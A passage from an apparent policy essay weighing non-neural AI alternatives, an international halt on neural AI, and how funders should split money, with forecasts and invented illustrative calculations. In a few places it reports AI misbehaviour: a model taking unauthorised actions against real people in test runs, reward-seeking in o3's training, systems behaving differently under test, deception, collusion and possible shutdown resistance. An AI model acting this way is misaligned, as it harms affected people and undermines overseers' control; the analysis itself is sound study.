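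There is some evidence that small groups gain less from better methods than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the innovations they tested helped equally at every scale, but together made training less than ten times as efficient. These innovations accounted for only about a tenth of the total improvement at the scale of 2023's models. Most of the rest came from changes that help large training runs more. In the example, a tenfold improvement would leave a small group needing 10²⁵ operations, still over the limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that developing better methods takes computing power, so limiting it may slow their discovery. But such limits would not stop people from discovering a method through experiments on toy problems.

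*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, measured in computation. A much more efficient method therefore seems possible in principle, but the estimate doesn't suggest that it would be symbolic or readable. AlexNot, the non-neural puzzle solver, uses very little computation but is far less capable than the best networks.

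### A sudden jump

Byrnes thinks that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, over no more than two years. The scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same progress. He reasons that language models become useful early because they copy what people already know. A system that starts from scratch, as AlphaZero did at board games, has to reach human level through its own learning, which can then take it further. Developers could also make it bigger and faster and run many copies. If training took only a couple of weeks and cost little, they would have more reason to keep improving the system than to release it, so outsiders might never get to test a weaker version.

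Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, expects developers to build a weaker and much less efficient version first, probably combined with language models and running on a large cluster. He thinks it would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Judging from DeepMind's Go programs, he estimates that progressing from skilled human to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much computing power the first working version needs. If it already filled a data centre, finding 300 times as many chips would take a long time, but if it ran on 29 chips, 300 times as many would be 8,700, which the largest companies already have.

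Another commenter pointed out that evolution builds on changes that are useful at the time, so the brain should contain many separate innovations, perhaps 20, and an AI with only some of them should already be useful. Byrnes replied that language models might still be able to do everything such an AI could. That reply becomes stronger as language models improve, because a new method must do more before anyone notices it.

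Byrnes also looks for evidence in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that people quickly found most of the efficiency available in the transformer, and have improved the core learning algorithm only about tenfold since 2018. Training a model as good as GPT-2 now costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the original $43,000 or so. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to the learning algorithm and 2.5 to other engineering. A new method that needed little data or computing power might therefore reach its limits even sooner. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and one successful method is a poor basis for predicting the next.

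A sudden jump is also much less likely if people have to approve each part of a system. A program that grows by pull requests can't advance faster than reviewers approve them, unless developers drop the reviews. The greater risk of surprise comes from non-neural systems that learn most of their contents by themselves.

### Help for neural networks

The alternative could speed up the development of neural networks just by supplying something they lack, such as a reliable grader or a better way to plan, even if it were expensive, arrived gradually and wasn't very capable. This has already happened with Lean, a tool for making proofs trustworthy whose proof checker contains no neural network. Having Lean check its attempts during training helped make DeepSeek-Prover-V2 a stronger network. Planning with rules written as code likewise helped Zeng and colleagues' models on ARC-AGI-3.

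One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* suspects that general AI will be a language model with extra parts attached. In that case, research on those parts would be research on neural systems, even if it were funded under another name. Byrnes doubts that most parts of the brain would help language models if added to them, because AI researchers already know the useful tricks. But his doubt is only about the brain, and proof checkers and planning programs provide much more direct evidence.

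### Reasons to worry less

People who understand a system can often control it better. They can limit how many steps ahead a search program looks and know exactly what the limit does. But they also have to know how many steps a dangerous plan needs. If a program is meant to reduce complaints about a company's products, closing the complaints line takes one step and fixing the products takes many, so a strict limit could prevent the program from planning the fix while still allowing it to close the line.

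Understanding also helps people make a system more powerful. Safety researchers would learn a great deal from the source code of a dangerous AI, but publishing the code would let anyone run the AI. Understanding therefore reduces the danger only if people learn to control the system before others can build it, and if the developers use that knowledge.

A design that is worse than neural networks at everything adds little danger, because anyone trying to win a race or do harm would choose a network. On current evidence, this applies to most non-neural systems. But if a law restricted only neural networks, the weaker design could become the most powerful legal option. The design might also catch up. If it costs ten times as much as a network for the same result, but becomes ten times more efficient each year while networks become three times more efficient, it will catch up in just under two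 years.

### Safeguards and their costs

**Staged publication** means releasing the least dangerous information first. A team could publish how well people predicted its system's behaviour, show the training method to a few reviewers, and release the method only after further tests. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, but two recent graduates published their own version of the full model after six months. Rivals can learn even from a partial announcement that a method works. Full secrecy, which MIRI chose for much of its research, leaves fewer outsiders to find mistakes. Byrnes thinks that excellent secrecy by a group far in the lead could slow the final stage by months at best, and would rule out public risk assessments and most outside safety research. Legal restrictions may not help much either, since American export restrictions on encryption failed to stop it from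 spreading and courts struck them down.

**Capability ceilings** limit what researchers build, for example by restricting a system's size, training or subject matter. A system that designs circuits may not need a world model that includes people. But under a ceiling, the team may never learn whether its design stays readable at a useful size, which is one of the main things a funder wants to know. Test scores make a poor ceiling for a system that keeps learning, since it could score below the ceiling and exceed it a week later. The limit should cover all its learning, including after the test.

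**Stopping rules** set out in advance which results would pause the work. One possible rule would pause it if the new method matched a neural network's score with a tenth of the operations at two sizes in a row. Barnett warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, which favours stopping early. The number of operations also has to grow in small steps between tests, because Byrnes thinks a single training run might take a system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. Going from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations in steps of at most threefold takes 11 steps, or nearly a year if each round of tests lasts a month. A false alarm would stop the project just when its results looked best, while competitors carried on. The rule should also give the final decision to someone whose job doesn't depend on the project. It should specify who may see the results after a pause, because the team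 will still know how to build the system.

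## The case for halting or slowing neural development first

A stopping rule pauses one project while its competitors carry on. Advocates of a halt want governments to stop everyone at once, and to do so before anyone relies on finding a replacement for neural networks. Their argument has four premises:

1. Neural networks may become dangerous soon.
2. No alternative will be ready by then.
3. A finished alternative would not stop other people from building neural networks.
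4. A halt would give every other approach more time.

If all four are true, an alternative developed without a halt would probably arrive too late or go unused, while a halt would help whichever approach eventually works. Someone could accept all this and still reject a halt as unenforceable or too costly.

### How soon neural networks could become dangerous

The most detailed recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. The speed-up could compound. If AI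 lets researchers do two years of work in one, and the resulting model doubles their speed again, the next two years of work will take six months.

The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for all developers together was 1.4. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without needing people, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. One year of acceleration is too little to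 establish a trend.

Fast progress also doesn't make a system misaligned. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review based only on that report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will stop applying as models improve, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

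In May, METR (2026) reviewed the danger from automated AI research and found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, one of the company's models took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

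Some prominent researchers think very capable AI could be only a few years away. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (November 2026). Shane Legg gives a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human abilities across all kinds of mental work, and Legg's minimal version would match what people can typically do.

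Others expect a longer wait. Steven Byrnes, for example, guesses that brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a combined forecast of a 50 per cent chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. The previous year's survey had put the date at 2060, so these forecasts can change a lot in a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform society over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. That is a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but a dangerous system inside an AI company could do harm before hospitals and banks adopted it.

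The evidence supports a serious chance of danger within a few years. The argument for a halt requires only that, so it doesn't depend on whether Christiano or Legg is right.

### MIRI's search for an alternative

MIRI, now the best-known organisation calling for a halt, earlier spent about three years, starting in 2017, trying to replace the foundations of machine learning. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* describes one aim as finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which would be transparent from the start and serve as an alternative to gradient descent. These foundations could be slower or less efficient than existing methods, but they had to apply to as many problems. MIRI also hoped to make parts of thinking transparent without returning to symbolic AI. It acknowledged that its algorithms would not be able to recognise pictures of cats any time soon.

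MIRI judged its progress by what it called deconfusion, becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Its example was infinity. If 8 + ∞ = ∞, subtracting ∞ from both sides seems to show that 8 = 0. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 could not have explained clearly what had gone wrong, but a student can today because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts. MIRI thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful optimiser at a goal.

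MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless there was a specific reason to release them, because it could not tell in advance which discoveries would help only with safety. Interval arithmetic is an example of a harmless discovery. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. This keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the development of machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat by itself. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in private, where they didn't have to judge whether an idea was dangerous before they had finished developing it. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside criticism and more difficulty in hiring and fundraising.

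In December 2020, MIRI announced that it was giving up on this research as its main effort. Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that they thought the field had a deadline and that they were moving too slowly to meet it. Some of the staff left, and others tried to rescue the work.

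This is weak evidence that no alternative can work. MIRI was small, spending about $7.4 million in 2020 on all its activities, and neural networks took decades to become useful. It is better evidence that an alternative won't be ready within a few years. MIRI's researchers badly wanted one and didn't require it to match neural networks' efficiency, yet they produced nothing they wanted to continue with. They kept the details private, so other researchers can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and a new team could easily repeat the same mistake.

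Later projects don't look much faster. Thane Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for a readable world model was three to five years, and that plan still has large gaps. ARIA has shifted from powerful AI to verified security software. AI could speed up this research, as it has sped up Anthropic's. But the companies building neural networks can use AI too, and they have far more staff and computing power, so faster research gives no reason to think that non-neural AI would arrive first.

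MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for other plans. GPT-4 was then more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, and politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It thought this plan was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other it knew of. One staff member published a dissent, arguing that MIRI could contribute most in the longer term through research.

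### What an alternative can and can't do about everyone else

Even if MIRI had succeeded, a company that preferred neural networks could have ignored the result, so the premise that an alternative doesn't stop others from building neural networks is largely correct.

MIRI's answer to this in its 2017 strategy was for a trustworthy project to build a limited AI just powerful enough to develop technology for ending the danger, for example by preventing anyone else from building a hostile superintelligence. That would have given one project enormous power, and MIRI's leaders no longer see a realistic way to do it.

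An alternative can also help by making a ban easier to accept. In 1987, when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict the gases destroying the ozone layer, chemical companies expected to have substitutes within a few years. Similarly, a company would give up less under a ban if it could replace its neural networks with something nearly as useful. This is a reason to work on both at once rather than leaving the alternative until after a halt, although the alternative can't take the halt's place.

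How much time a halt would provide depends on who takes part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't make anyone else stop, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI spent longer than that on its own unsuccessful search for new foundations. A short halt would therefore mostly help methods that are nearly ready, and early-stage research would need a worldwide halt lasting many years.

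A halt would also let interpretability researchers study the same networks for years instead of starting again with each new model. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the alignment problem to smarter people. Researchers working on non-neural AI would benefit only if the halt allowed them to continue.

### What the law would have to limit

A halt has to define what people must stop doing. It could restrict a type of program, an amount of computing or a level of ability, and people could get around each restriction in a different way.

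| The limit applies to | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Harmless non-neural software stays legal | Developers can switch to a dangerous design outside the definition |
| Computing power | Inspectors can check the planned amount before training starts | Better methods achieve more with the same amount |
| Capability | It concerns the danger itself | Nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it |

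Scher and colleagues warn that banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to race toward superintelligence with some method the ban doesn't cover. Such a ban would naturally appeal to people who think neural networks are the whole problem. Hybrids also make it hard to decide what to ban. Gemini, a neural network, wrote game-playing programs that then ran without it and contained no neural network themselves. A ban on using networks would permit those programs, and extending it to anything made with a network's help would cover a large share of modern software.

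Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they don't think anyone can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before it exists. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody can safely test. Tests of lesser abilities are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A system may also behave differently during a test, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

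The draft agreement therefore relies mainly on limiting computing power. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, the most that could go unmonitored, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

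That protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years 16 chips could do in 81 days what would previously have taken them two years. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips.

The proposal also has a problem that has become more serious since Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025. They wanted people to keep the benefits of existing models, which did not then seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true, which makes a halt more urgent but also harder to design. If a halt stopped large training runs but let people use current models for AI research, those models might find the more efficient methods that the agreement is meant to prevent.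 Scher and colleagues accept that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them. This would be more intrusive, and nobody knows how well it would work.

### Whether to exempt non-neural research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict some non-neural AI research. Article VIII of their draft covers machine learning and "research in other artificial intelligence paradigms", where the work would materially advance progress toward superintelligence. Their notes mention brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, a nickname for symbolic AI). Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, would remain legal. The draft would probably allow a program that proves a firewall secure, but it might not allow a general-purpose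 learning system meant to replace neural networks.

However, the draft's wording leaves a gap for non-neural AI. It defines a training run in terms of adjusting an AI's parameters, and defines parameters as numbers that govern how information passes through a neural network. Under a literal reading, a program-synthesis search that used no neural network would not count as a training run, however much computing it used. It might also run on ordinary processors, which the rules for AI chips don't clearly cover. The research restrictions could still apply, but Scher and colleagues concede that work on a new paradigm might need only a few people and common hardware. A halt of this kind would work well against giant neural networks but much less well against an alternative that needed few resources.

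A halt would not necessarily give every approach more time. If governments ban all research toward general AI, the search for a safer kind has to stop too. If they exempt anything non-neural, companies that can no longer train networks will put their money and best researchers into non-neural research, and the next dangerous system could come from the least supervised part of the field.

The draft divides restricted research into "prohibited" work and "controlled" work, which could continue if governments monitored it and let an international body review it. A possible compromise based on this division would leave narrow tools and proof checkers unrestricted but control all general learning methods, neural or not, with outside tests before each increase in size. The main drawback is that more people would see the results, and reviewers especially should not spread methods that need only a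 few chips. Even so, a rule based on what a system might become able to do is safer than one based on whether it contains a neural network.

### Objections to a halt

Very large AI projects are quite easy to find, which would help in enforcing a halt, though many people doubt that anyone could enforce one. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with the power of 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably locate those with 10,000, but that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The supply of new chips is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under the draft, countries would have 120 days to register their larger groups of chips and move them into monitored facilities.

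Inspections are a weaker part of the plan. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spies and whistleblowers, and could threaten to leave the agreement.

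Another common objection is that a rival would win by continuing. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement in which both sides stop and can check on each other. Both would still have an incentive to cheat. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. A treaty on superintelligence might not survive a single failure of that kind. Scher and colleagues propose denying chips to countries that stay out, then imposing sanctions, and if necessary disrupting dangerous projects by other means. Using force against a nuclear power could start a war, so a halt would replace some of the danger from AI with a risk of war, which governments understand better but have not eliminated.

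Stockpiled computing power could also make the end of a halt more dangerous than its beginning. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, anyone who resumed training could use 32 times as much computing power as before, and years of progress might happen all at once. Scher and colleagues propose letting the council limit chip production. Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. But people would lose the use of existing AI. The danger of a sudden jump is a better reason to lift a halt gradually than to avoid starting one.

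A halt would also delay the benefits of better AI. People could keep using current models, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but they would have to wait for anything that needs a more capable general system. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much danger the halt removes. Suppose better AI would prevent five million deaths a year, so a ten-year halt would mean 50 million more deaths. If the halt reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive today, on average, and would be worthwhile. If it reduced the chance by only half a point, it would save 40 million and do more harm than good. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction.

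Safety researchers might also lose out, because they learn a lot from the latest models. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking became much stronger late in o3's training, so studying only the early version would have been misleading. Researchers would still have plenty to study during a halt, since 50 to 100 models were above the draft's main limit by mid-2025 and none of them is close to being understood. The draft also lets the international body make exceptions for safety evaluations. But after a long halt, researchers could know the models of 2026 very well and still be unsure whether their methods would work on stronger ones.

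Some AI companies hope that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to take the worry about trustworthiness seriously.

Finally, enforcement would require governments to monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so this surveillance could be fairly narrow at first. They also argue that without an agreement, as few as one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom than the surveillance. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long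 time before it protected them from anything.

Governments could also begin with MIRI's less drastic fallback proposal, an "off switch" made up of the laws and technical systems they would need to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Registering chips and training inspectors would help build it even if no halt followed. Deciding when to use it would be difficult, because by the time a government has clear evidence that an AI system is dangerous, it may no longer be able to control that system.

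### Politics in 2026

Voluntary restraint weakened during the year. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised this decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A company that pauses alone risks handing the lead to a less careful rival, which is why advocates of a halt want governments to bind every company at once.

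In international declarations, governments and companies have so far committed to much less than a halt. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States and China, the two countries a halt would most depend on, did not sign.

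Politicians are at least paying more attention. In September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by "rogue AI", partly because of the Hugging Face incident. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president stressed that lawmakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done.

The public is more worried about AI than government policies suggest. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both main parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. However, people can want slower development without supporting a halt or accepting foreign inspectors in American data centres, and the poll result doesn't show how many would accept either.

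On 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Such a framework might not include a halt. If countries took the full year, they would finish about five weeks before the end of 2027, by which time Legg thinks minimal AGI will probably exist.

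## Dividing money and researchers between the options

Funders have to divide their money before anyone knows whether a halt will come or how soon neural AI will become dangerous. Supporters of non-neural AI ask for a share as a hedge, but not every non-neural project would serve as a hedge.

### What makes an alternative a hedge

An airline can agree today on the price of next year's fuel. The contract is a hedge because it saves the airline a lot of money if fuel gets more expensive, which is when the rest of its business suffers. If fuel gets cheaper, the airline loses a little.

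To serve as a hedge, non-neural AI would have to be useful if neural AI proved unsafe. Developers could switch to it before they built dangerous neural systems. It could protect people from neural systems built by others, as a verified firewall would. Or it could be ready for people to develop instead of larger networks if a halt came.

Plenty of good research does none of these. A readable program that diagnosed heart disease as well as a neural network would help patients, but it would do nothing about a misaligned agent inside an AI company. A funder could reasonably pay for it as medical research, but not as a safety hedge.

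A non-neural replacement for neural networks has to do most of what they do, and AI companies have to want it. A small team could show that its method works on a smaller scale and then persuade one of the largest companies to adopt it, so the team wouldn't need to build a general AI before those companies did. A defensive tool can be much narrower, and the people it protects are the ones who have to adopt it. An alternative meant for use after a halt in neural network development would compete only with the networks that already existed, so it could be less capable than networks would otherwise have become.

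### A model of the hedge's value

A rough formula for the value of a non-neural programme is

value = *T* × *W* × *A* − *D*.

*T* is the chance that the programme finishes before neural AI becomes dangerous. *W* is the chance that the result works, meaning it is both safe and capable enough. *A* is the chance that enough people then adopt it to prevent a catastrophe. *D* is the chance that the research itself causes a catastrophe, for instance by making neural networks more capable. The formula is based on the assumption that neural AI will cause a catastrophe unless something prevents it.

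To estimate *T*, we can assume that dangerous neural AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. If there is an even chance that it arrives within *m* years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 2^(−*n*/*m*). An eight-year programme then has a 2^(−8/3), or 16 per cent, chance of finishing in time if the median arrival is three years away, and a 69 per cent chance if the median is 15 years away.

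The other inputs in the table and those in the later calculations are invented, so the results show only how the answer depends on each factor.

| Situation | In time | Works | Adopted | Value before subtracting added danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival in 3 years | 16% | 5% | 30% | 0.24% |
| Median arrival in 15 years | 69% | 5% | 30% | 1.04% |
| Ten-year halt | 100% | 5% | 80% | 4% |

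If the halt starts at once, lasts the full ten years and allows non-neural research to continue, it makes the programme about 17 times as valuable as in the first row. If such a halt has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the programme's value with a three-year median is 0.42 per cent, and nearly half of that comes from the case in which the halt happens. So the hedge's value depends heavily on politics, even for a funder who never gives money to a campaign.

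Without a halt, even a programme certain to work would be worth only 4.7 per cent in the first row, because it would probably arrive too late or go unused. Doubling the chance of adoption, perhaps through a law that rewards readable systems, would add as much value as doubling the chance that the research works.

Someone who feels sure that dangerous AI will arrive in two to five years should set *T* to zero, since the 16 per cent comes entirely from the possibility that dangerous AI takes longer than eight years to arrive. AI assistance could shorten the programme, and finishing in four years instead of eight would raise *T* from 16 to 40 per cent. But if the same assistance also halved the time until dangerous neural AI, *T* would fall back to 16 per cent.

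Added danger can easily outweigh benefits this small. A programme worth 0.24 per cent that has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe still has a net benefit of 0.14 per cent. But if neural AI has only a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the benefit shrinks to about 0.05 per cent, while the research could still do harm if neural AI would have been safe. The programme then probably does more harm than good. A person who thinks neural AI is fairly safe therefore has two reasons to avoid a risky hedge.

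Defensive tools look better in this model. Suppose a verified firewall takes three years, has a 50 per cent chance of working and a 60 per cent chance of adoption, but would stop only one in twenty catastrophes. The last three figures multiply to 1.5 per cent, the same as the replacement's 5 per cent times 30 per cent. But with a three-year median, the firewall has a 50 per cent chance of being in time, so it is worth 0.75 per cent, about three times as much as the replacement.

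### What would change the ranking

A programme can have positive value and still be a poor use of money. The next table compares three ways to spend $100 million. For the campaign, the second column of percentages shows the chance that a halt would prevent the catastrophe. For neural safety, it shows the chance that companies would use the results and that the results would be enough.

| Use of the money | Years needed | Chance the money produces success | Chance success prevents the catastrophe | Value with a 3-year median | Value with a 15-year median |
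|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-neural replacement | 8 | 5% | 30% | 0.24% | 1.04% |
| Campaign for a halt | 4 | 2% | 50% | 0.40% | 0.83% |
| Making neural systems safer | 2 | 1% | 80% | 0.50% | 0.73% |

The order reverses between the last two columns. With a three-year median, the replacement would need about an 11 per cent chance of working to overtake neural safety. With a 15-year median, it ranks first in the table but drops to last if its chance of working is below about 3.5 per cent. Funders' estimates of that chance could easily differ by enough to change the ranking, since nobody has built the method.

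If a funder treats the two medians as equally likely, the replacement comes to 0.64 per cent, the campaign to 0.61 and neural safety to 0.62. These differences are too small to mean anything, because the inputs are guesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that many preparations may not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines, and recommends favouring investments that are valuable across many scenarios. Neural safety best fits that recommendation, since its value varies least between the table's two columns and the replacement's varies most.

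The length of a halt matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable AI and safety research. In one scenario, developing the most capable system takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A regulator wants to limit the risk in any one month, but can delay development by at most 12 months before a rival catches up.

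The final system would be about 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the company can finish in roughly 17 of its 30 months. But Gan writes that extra time "is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection." If that research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and the regulator can't keep both the cap and the deadline.

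Doing safety research first could cut the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent if the research is productive enough, but customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

A 12-month delay would do little to help an eight-year programme. In the invented comparison with a three-year median, it would raise the replacement's chance of success from 0.24 to 0.30 per cent and neural safety's from 0.50 to 0.63 per cent, so neural safety's lead would grow. A ten-year halt would raise the replacement's chance to 4 per cent and neural safety's to only 0.8 per cent. The 0.8 figure is probably too low, since researchers with ten years to study the same networks should have more than a 1 per cent chance of success.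 Still, expecting a short pause is a reason to fund neural safety, and expecting a long halt is a reason to start on alternatives now.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes moving computing power from capability to safety as a form of differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Non-neural research qualifies only if it helps protection more than capability. A proof checker might not qualify if companies also use it to train stronger networks.

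### Approaches that fail together

The close results in the even-odds case suggest spreading the money, but this helps only if the approaches fail for different reasons. If two approaches each fail half the time and the correlation between their failures is *r*, the chance that both fail is

0.25 + 0.25*r*.

If two approaches each fail 50 per cent of the time and their failures are independent (*r* = 0), both fail 25 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, both fail 45 per cent of the time, so adding the second approach reduces the chance of total failure by only five percentage points. A worse second approach that failed 70 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, would reduce the chance of total failure to 35 per cent.

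Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to alignment. Ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but would be no better than one technique if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability, early deception by the AI or collusion between AI systems.

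The three techniques that are easiest to add to today's training are training on people's feedback, training on an AI's feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. They share most of their weaknesses, and all three could fail under five of the seven conditions. Scientist AI, the proposed predictor without goals, had far fewer weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Companies would therefore be tempted not to use it.

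The comparison is based on judgements rather than an experiment, and it isn't entirely consistent. The summary table marks it as unclear whether a jump in ability would defeat Scientist AI, but the discussion treats this as a definite weakness. All seven techniques involve neural networks, so the study can't show that abandoning them would make failures more independent.

Funders could also diversify without leaving neural networks, by supporting both debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the activity inside a network that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find only one condition under which both would clearly fail, when a system behaves well in training but generalises dangerously elsewhere. Nobody yet knows whether the two techniques work well together, but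 finding out would probably take less than eight years.

Non-neural projects could also fail together. Suppose a funder backs five replacements, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 23 per cent. But if all five take eight years and companies dislike them for the same reason, they share the 16 per cent chance of being in time and the 30 per cent chance of adoption. The chance that at least one works, arrives in time and is adopted is then about 1.1 per cent, for five times the money of a single project. Adding one defensive tool that takes three years might do more than a fifth replacement.

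Dung and Mai make a better case for the hedge when they recommend keeping some methods in reserve. Developers might not need a different kind of training today, but they would benefit from having one ready if AI systems began to resist being switched off. A reserve has to be usable at short notice, however, so somebody would have to maintain working software and a team that understood it, not just publish a few papers.

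### Research that others leave alone

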